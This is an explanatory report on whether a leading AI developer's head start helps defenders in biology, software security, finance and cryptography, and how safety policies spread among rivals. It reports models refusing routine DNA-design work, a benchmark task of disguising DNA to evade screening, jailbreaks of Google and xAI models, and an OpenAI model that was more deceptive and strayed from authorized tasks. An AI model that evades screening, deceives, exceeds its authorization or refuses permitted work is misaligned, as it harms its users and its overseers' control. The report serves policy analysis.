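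The models often failed when participants needed to choose DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models are much better at this kind of design. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that a DNA supplier's security checks would miss them, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Every model beat the median score of the human experts, who had doctorates or equivalent experience and could write code. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the fragments perfectly in every run.

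The models did worst at disguising fragments, a task for which no published method exists. The experts had at most five hours for each job, and some lost marks through programming mistakes, so a biologist working with a programmer might have done much better. Still, the robot programs worked outside the simulation. In three laboratory tests, programs written by an older OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly each time, after a person passed the error messages back to the model.

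Two of the eight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, had open weights, so the leading companies had no lead left in these skills for defenders to use. The models still differed sharply in how often they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request to disguise DNA, even though the testers had worded the request to hide its purpose. The open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few requests or none. The two newer Claude models also refused more than half of the requests to design ordinary fragments, which is routine work for many biologists.

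*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that AI appears to help more with computer tasks than with hands-on laboratory work. It cites a study of computer tasks in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also cites an analysis that argues hands-on skill is less of a barrier than most researchers think, and that found current models could accurately guide someone through producing live poliovirus. A beginner might not be able to follow even accurate guidance, but the finding is a reason not to rely on the 2025 trial for reassurance. That trial also tested people working alone. Chan and colleagues point out that an organized group can pool its members' skills, and that an insider can get past checks that would stop a stranger.

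Some of the risk comes from AI tools for biology rather than general-purpose models, and a careful company that leads in chatbots and coding agents has no control over these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. The survey classed some of the most advanced tools as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The developers of one tool, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training it on 110 such viruses.

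Anthropic's own judgements suggest that the danger from its models grew during 2026. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Other developers may be close behind, since The Next Web reported that the nonprofit SaferAI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading models. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks it was given.

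### How long biological defences take

Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical DNA, and most people buy it from a supplier. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. AI weakens this defence because it can help design a sequence that does the same harm as a listed one but looks different from anything on the list.

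A careful leading developer can help by testing its model against the screening software and privately telling DNA suppliers what the software missed. The suppliers could then fix the software before attackers had a similar model. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, or a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Getting everyone to screen takes much longer than improving the software. The US government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and did not replace it until 2023.

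Vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than any plausible lead would last. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat being identified.

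Even if it succeeds, the 100 days begin only when scientists have identified the disease. The earlier exposure calculation does not fit this kind of defence because it counts the months after a developer discovers a capability. Nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, but governments can use a seven-month lead to prepare factories and start on the stockpiles and broad vaccines that Toner recommends. Most of that work takes years too.

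Earlier detection would help whatever pathogen the attacker used. If infections double every four days, an outbreak grows 128-fold in four weeks, so a monitoring system that detected it four weeks sooner would find it at less than 1% of the size. Building such a system requires laboratories, trained staff and steady funding in many countries, so a government that waited for a leading developer's warning would probably start too late.

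### Project Glasswing

Defenders can do the most with a few months of lead time in software, because they can use the same AI models as attackers to find the vulnerabilities attackers would target. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to organizations responsible for widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. About 50 organizations had access at first, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

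By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source security program that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

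It is less certain how many of these discoveries depended on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, since an attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of it.

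Epoch AI had only indirect evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But they had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

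If that is right, withholding Mythos Preview did more to keep attackers from exploiting flaws than from finding them, and defenders not on Anthropic's list could have made a good start with models already on sale.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to its list, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care. It wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. If so, its list of about 200 covers at most one in a thousand of them.

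The period of exclusive access was also short. The original partners had the model for nine weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public on June 9. On June 2, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew nobody else had either. FAR.AI could not break Fable 5's safeguards in July, so the release may have been reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards became ready that week or Anthropic relaxed its standard.

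### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which unpaid volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happened to the flaws it found. The table gives the figures for November 2.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
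| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of everything reported to them. By May 22, they had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

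Even if maintainers made all 629 patches after April 7, they averaged only about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need about four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports if no new ones arrived. This estimate is crude because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, many reports were recent, and some of the flaws are too minor to be worth fixing. Still, seven months would be enough only if the backlog were several times easier to clear than it appears.

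Critics thought the results were poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Between September 8 and November 2, the total number of findings rose by 11,813 and the number of fixes on the list by 15. The number of findings identified as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,650. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If so, some of those people could be attackers.

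VulnCheck also found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it argues that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could also mean that Glasswing worked, and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers had a model that could exploit them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and judged the criticism only partly valid. He noted that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the repair doesn't appear in Anthropic's count. Glasswing may therefore have protected commercial software much better than the table suggests.

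Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report, agree with it and publish a new version. In the first three weeks after Anthropic began selling its Claude Security tool, customers used the older Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why better AI searches do not speed up repairs by much. They divide the cost of a repair into stages. If N is the number of possible flaws and π is the share that are real, the cost of each accepted fix is

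(G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

G is the cost of finding possible flaws, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing tests and patches, and T the cost of maintainers' time reviewing and releasing the fixes. Suppose a search finds 1,000 possible flaws for $10,000, and half of them are real. Checking each possible flaw takes an hour, preparing a fix for each real one takes four hours, and reviewing each fix takes three, all at $100 an hour. Each fix then costs $920. Making the search free would lower this only to $900, but halving the time people spend on the other stages would lower it to $470.

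In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft tried to save maintainers some of that time by reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

A patch protects people only after they install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but two months later the attack still disabled computers in hospitals and companies around the world. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI that is better at writing exploits increases this danger by shortening the time between the patch and a working attack. The software industry usually keeps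 a flaw's details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, but it adopted those periods when exploits took longer to write.

### When attackers could download a similar model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and it is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither could complete the institute's hardest simulation. These results do not establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI found the largest jump.

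Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the model's training, but the model still reached this level, so the omission gave defenders little extra time.

Defenders might have expected a longer lead. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary leading model would have matched it in November 2026. Open-weight models usually trail by four to seven months, so they would have matched it between March and June 2027. But on AISI's simulations, an open-weight model matched it in November 2026. Epoch AI and AISI measured different skills, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a leader's unusually large jump does not guarantee a longer lead than usual.

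The model also arrived about a month before the earliest date in Anthropic's June forecast, so anyone planning repairs around that forecast would have been late.

### Finance: payments, suppliers and confidence

An attack on the financial system would probably begin with the same hacking skills, so repairs made under Glasswing help banks too. One bank in the program also used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Frauds of that size are routine, and an attack would have to spread from one institution to many others to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

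The damage from a cyberattack on one bank could spread to others through payments, even if nobody steals anything. Banks hold much less money in their central bank accounts than they pay out in a day, because they rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10 billion, Bank B owes Bank C $10 billion, and Bank C owes Bank A $10 billion, but each has only $2 billion in its account. On an ordinary day, they pass the same money around until every debt is settled. If malware stops Bank A from sending payments but not from receiving them, Bank B can send only its own $2 billion to Bank C, which can then send $4 billion to Bank A. Bank A ends up with all $6 billion, and $24 billion of the $30 billion owed remains unpaid.

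Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which damaged communications in lower Manhattan and left some banks unable to send payments. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion the next day to keep money moving, many times its usual daily lending. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, by the economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee, later estimated that the effects of a cyberattack disabling any one of the five most active American banks would spread to 38% of the payment network on average. The paper does not estimate how likely such an attack is, and it predates AI models that can hack.

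Emergency loans work best when the central bank knows that a bank is sound and has only lost its connection. If attackers had altered the bank's records, nobody would know at first who owed what. The bank would have to find a copy of its data from before the attack and reconstruct every payment since then. A backup system that had copied the false records would not help.

Attackers can reach many institutions at once through a shared supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals. That was an accident, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, but an attacker who controlled such an update could make it much more destructive. Current models can already attempt part of such an attack. According to TechInformed, the simulated attack that British and American testers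 use includes a stage in which the model tries to break into the system that builds and delivers a company's software. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both joined Glasswing at its launch, so two important suppliers got early access.

The damage could also spread through fear. On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. The bank had made real losses and had not been hacked. But customers who cannot log in, and who read that their bank has lost its records, may try to move their money before anyone can establish whether that is true. Customers of other banks that use the same supplier may do the same.

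No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis, with or without AI, so the evidence for finance is weaker than for software. Finance also has remedies that other targets lack, and much of the damage can be undone, unlike deaths from a disease. Authorities can close markets for a day, reverse fraudulent transfers, guarantee deposits and lend to banks that are short of cash. These measures could stop a computer failure from becoming a depression.

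International standards call for the most important payment systems to resume work within two hours of a disruption. A bank can use a few months' warning to install patches, practise restoring its records from a clean copy and arrange other ways to pay, but reducing the whole industry's dependence on a few suppliers takes much longer. The European Commission proposed a law on the digital resilience of banks and their suppliers in September 2020, and it did not apply until January 2025.

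The leading developer's choice of partners matters a good deal for this kind of attack. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named at the launch. It has a large security staff and could probably have protected itself better than most banks even without early access. A small company that processes payments for hundreds of local banks might be an easier target and have much more to gain from it.

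### How far seven months goes

| | Evidence that AI helps attackers | Time that defences take | What defenders can do in about seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strong for design on a computer; weak and out of date for laboratory work by beginners | Years to get all DNA suppliers to screen; about 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine | Improve screening software and buy some equipment |
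| Software | Strong for finding flaws, writing exploits and attacking simulated networks | Two weeks on average to patch a serious open-source flaw; possibly years to clear the backlog | Repair the products of large companies and the most serious open-source flaws |
| Finance | Indirect, because attackers would use the same hacking skills | Hours to restore a well-prepared system; years to change rules for suppliers | Patch major systems, rehearse recovery and plan emergency lending |

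A few months' delay helps defenders most in software, where an attack is least likely to kill millions of people, and least in biology, where a single attack could. A careful leading developer may still be right to withhold a model that is dangerous in biology, because every month without an attack is valuable. But it should not expect defenders to be ready when its lead runs out, so it has more reason to look for ways to stop the capability from spreading at all.

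### The cryptography findings of December 2026

By December 2026, the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and bank transfers secret and proves who sent them. Patching a single program could not remove the danger. The companies told the US government before describing the weaknesses in public. According to a New York Times report summarized by Digg, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

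In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but people outside the companies and the government cannot check this until they learn which systems are affected.

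Supporters of a careful leader hope for this outcome. The developers with the strongest models discovered a danger, warned the authorities and kept the details from attackers. A developer that published everything at once would have told criminals and defenders on the same day, and defenders would have had far more work to do.

Replacing cryptography is among the slowest repairs in computing, because the same method may be built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and factory machines. In 2005, researchers described a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Others demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and the US government gave its agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. The government began looking for methods that can withstand quantum computers in 2016, and in 2024 it finished the first standards, which most organizations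 then still had to install. Replacing a method also doesn't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already stored, because the spy can read them if the old method is later broken.

If the new weaknesses require changes on that scale, a lead of several months would give defenders time only to begin the work, by identifying the most exposed systems and choosing replacements. The companies would have to keep the secret for years to protect everyone else.

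Keeping a mathematical discovery secret may be harder than protecting a model's weights. Someone who steals a model needs to copy an enormous file, but an employee might be able to explain a mathematical idea in a conversation. Other developers may also make the same discovery independently, particularly now that they know there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that the companies should disclose such findings carefully but nobody should slow the research, because discoveries may not stay in one country or a few laboratories.

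In this case, two companies had findings to restrict. If just one had restricted its findings, the public would have been protected only from the weaknesses the other had not found.

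## Whether rivals adopt a careful leader's practices or weaken them

A careful leader can protect the public for longer than its lead lasts if rivals copy its precautions. Since 2023, rivals have copied several of Anthropic's precautions, sometimes within months. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have written exceptions into their rules that could apply if a competitor is less careful.

### How safety policies spread

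On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. GovAI says no company had published such a document before. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of the deadline.

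Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar standards. The order of events is consistent with this, but governments were also pressing for such standards. In autumn 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit it was hosting. Meta and xAI waited more than a year after Anthropic and then met a public deadline, so they seem more likely to have been keeping a promise to governments than competing for recruits or customers.

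California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's example may have mattered most by giving lawmakers something to copy, since a company can't drop a legal duty on its own as it can a voluntary policy. The laws still leave companies considerable freedom to decide how strict their frameworks are.

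### How biology safeguards spread

Stronger safeguards against biological weapons spread faster, but Anthropic was not clearly first. In January 2025, it published its research on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it later used to protect its models. In April, OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical requests to its o3 and o4-mini models. In May, Anthropic turned on its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the safeguards its framework required. In August, Google reported that one of its models might be close to the company's own threshold.

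The dates fit better with each rival acting when its own tests found something worrying than with rivals simply imitating Anthropic, because several companies' models reached similar levels of ability within a few months. Imitators would have acted after Anthropic did, whatever their own models could do. The earlier policies may still have helped by committing each company in advance to act on a worrying result.

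Rivals' copies of the leader's safety practices did not always work as well as the originals. Google and xAI both had safety frameworks, yet FAR.AI's testers could jailbreak their models cheaply in July 2026. Recruits and customers who care about safety can read a company's published policy, but only expert testers can find out whether its filters work. Companies may therefore be rewarded more for a good policy than for effective filters. Public rankings like FAR.AI's could change that.

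Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. The company says this mostly did not happen, because its test results were too ambiguous for it to make a strong case to others.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Dropping that limit was a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2023 version rated a model's risk after safeguards, so a very capable model could count as medium risk if its safeguards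 were good enough.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would confirm that the danger from other models had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic had included a similar exception six months earlier, in the October 2024 version of its policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to act.

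These exceptions make the most sense when the careless rival publishes its weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict filters on OpenAI's model protect hardly anybody and get in the way of honest customers. The exceptions are harder to justify when the rival keeps its weights private, because the rival can still improve its filters or close an attacker's account.

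Suppose three companies sell equally capable models whose filters block 95%, 90% and 40% of dangerous requests. The first two could both drop to 50% and still be more protective than the third. If the third then improved its filters to 95%, attackers would do best to use the two models whose filters had been weakened. OpenAI's conditions might prevent this, but only if OpenAI applied them strictly while losing customers to the careless rival.

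### Anthropic's changing promises

Critics say Anthropic has repeatedly broken its commitments. After talking with Amodei, some early investors believed that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed competing models on most common tests. Some employees have described the earlier restraint as a strategy rather than a promise. The critics' evidence is mostly people's memories of private conversations.

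The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to plan for a pause in training and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Later versions omit this commitment, and the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not mention its removal. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current level. The changelog records this change under March 2025, although critics say Anthropic had already removed the promise in October 2024.

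In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is reasonable for amateurs seeking biological weapons, but a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it invites suspicion, even when its reasons are good.

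The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, although since October 2024 it had allowed itself to lower the standard if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It replaced this promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cited the danger of stopping while others went ahead, and a study by the research organization RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining future requirements loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Defenders of the change add that the policy always allowed for revisions and had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other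 developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic now makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, delaying if necessary |
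| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. None of the three covers a situation where a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

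The new policy's effect on misuse depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they were in May 2025. For new weapons that could kill as many people as COVID-19, it recommends that every developer be able to withstand well-funded attackers, including thieves. But it promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise governments on the most likely threats.

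Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. The July revision also required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from the public versions.

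Anthropic has changed its promises, several times in its own favor, as critics say, but this does not establish that its safeguards against misuse became weaker. Claude Fable 5 was one of only two models to withstand FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. Weakening the promises may do more harm by influencing other developers. GovAI hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's new risk reports, but worries that they will use Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments as an excuse to weaken their own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The dates do not show who influenced whom, since OpenAI adopted its exception six months after Anthropic adopted one and ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

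### What made OpenAI tighten its rules

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026. It paused some work on an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

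OpenAI also began to require a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models. The system checks all the text a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing required, so a ten-week training run takes twelve weeks on the same hardware. On Epoch AI's general index, the leading companies have sometimes overtaken one another after two or three weeks. A company that adopts such monitoring may therefore lose its lead unless it buys more chips or its rivals adopt the monitoring too.

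OpenAI accepted this drawback after an accident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence of Astra's abilities. Neither reason involved a competitor's good example. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in, because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that month that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

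By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra with stronger safeguards. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind.

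The same day, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model planned for release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. These are mainly problems of control rather than misuse, and customers would dislike them too, so safety and profit did not conflict completely. Still, OpenAI gave up a release in a close race. A month later, Anthropic led it by one point on Artificial Analysis' index, and OpenAI did not release the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

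### A laboratory race

A company's decisions have many causes, so the effect of a rival's behavior is hard to isolate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tried to isolate it with a game. The researchers analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more right away.

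The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A single unsafe choice could nearly double a player's score. If both players chose safe development for nine rounds, each would earn 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who made one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize and earn 110.4 points. Even in the group where the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, one unsafe round in nine would carry only a 10% chance, so the player could expect about 99 points.

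The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. If a player would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time, doubling the odds would raise that to two-thirds. But in the statistical model they had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could plausibly explain that increase.

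The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker. In one analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. In another, which did not account for players' first choices, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

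The game is a limited guide to companies. The players were strangers who could not negotiate, publish test results or lose customers. The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas most victims of a misuse catastrophe would have no connection to the company whose model the attacker used. Companies may therefore have less reason to be careful than these players did. But if people take risks in response to a rival's risks, they may also become more careful when a rival is careful, as Anthropic hopes its competitors will. The researchers warn that their data cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's.

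### Trying to slow down together

Real companies can talk to one another, and in the autumn of 2026 several publicly discussed slowing down. Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States pursue cooperation with China on safety. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

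Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. If rivals did the same, each company could have better evidence that the others were keeping an agreement. Without such evidence, a company that slows down has to take its competitors' word that they are slowing down too.

On September 29, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. The Accord has no legal force, but the same article reports that the administration was considering turning the commitments into binding rules.

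Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On that reading, the companies agreed to more scrutiny but not to a slower pace. That scrutiny could still matter a good deal at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team that summer. It would matter less if each company could choose a lenient auditor.

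An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, though each may independently limit its own. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

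This legal risk is greater for a joint slowdown than for the race to the top. A company that adopts a rival's safeguard because recruits or customers want it has made no agreement with that rival.

A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the problem. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported combining joint action by the leading companies with government measures, and promised detailed proposals on pacing later. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation, including limits on how quickly AI could improve itself. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

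Moonshot and Amazon, the developers of the best open-weight models, were not among the companies at the White House. A binding American version of the Accord could cover Amazon, but it would be much harder to enforce against Moonshot in Beijing. A developer outside the Accord may still take precautions, as Moonshot did when it left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. But Moonshot chose that limit itself, and no American auditor could have required a stricter one before the company published the weights.

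## Whether it matters which country leads

American laws and auditors can restrain American companies, but Moonshot and DeepSeek answer to the Chinese government. Some American executives and officials therefore think the leading developer's country itself affects safety. In his September essay, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He expects projects tied to China's Communist Party to risk losing control of AI. He thinks that even if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He concludes that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead.

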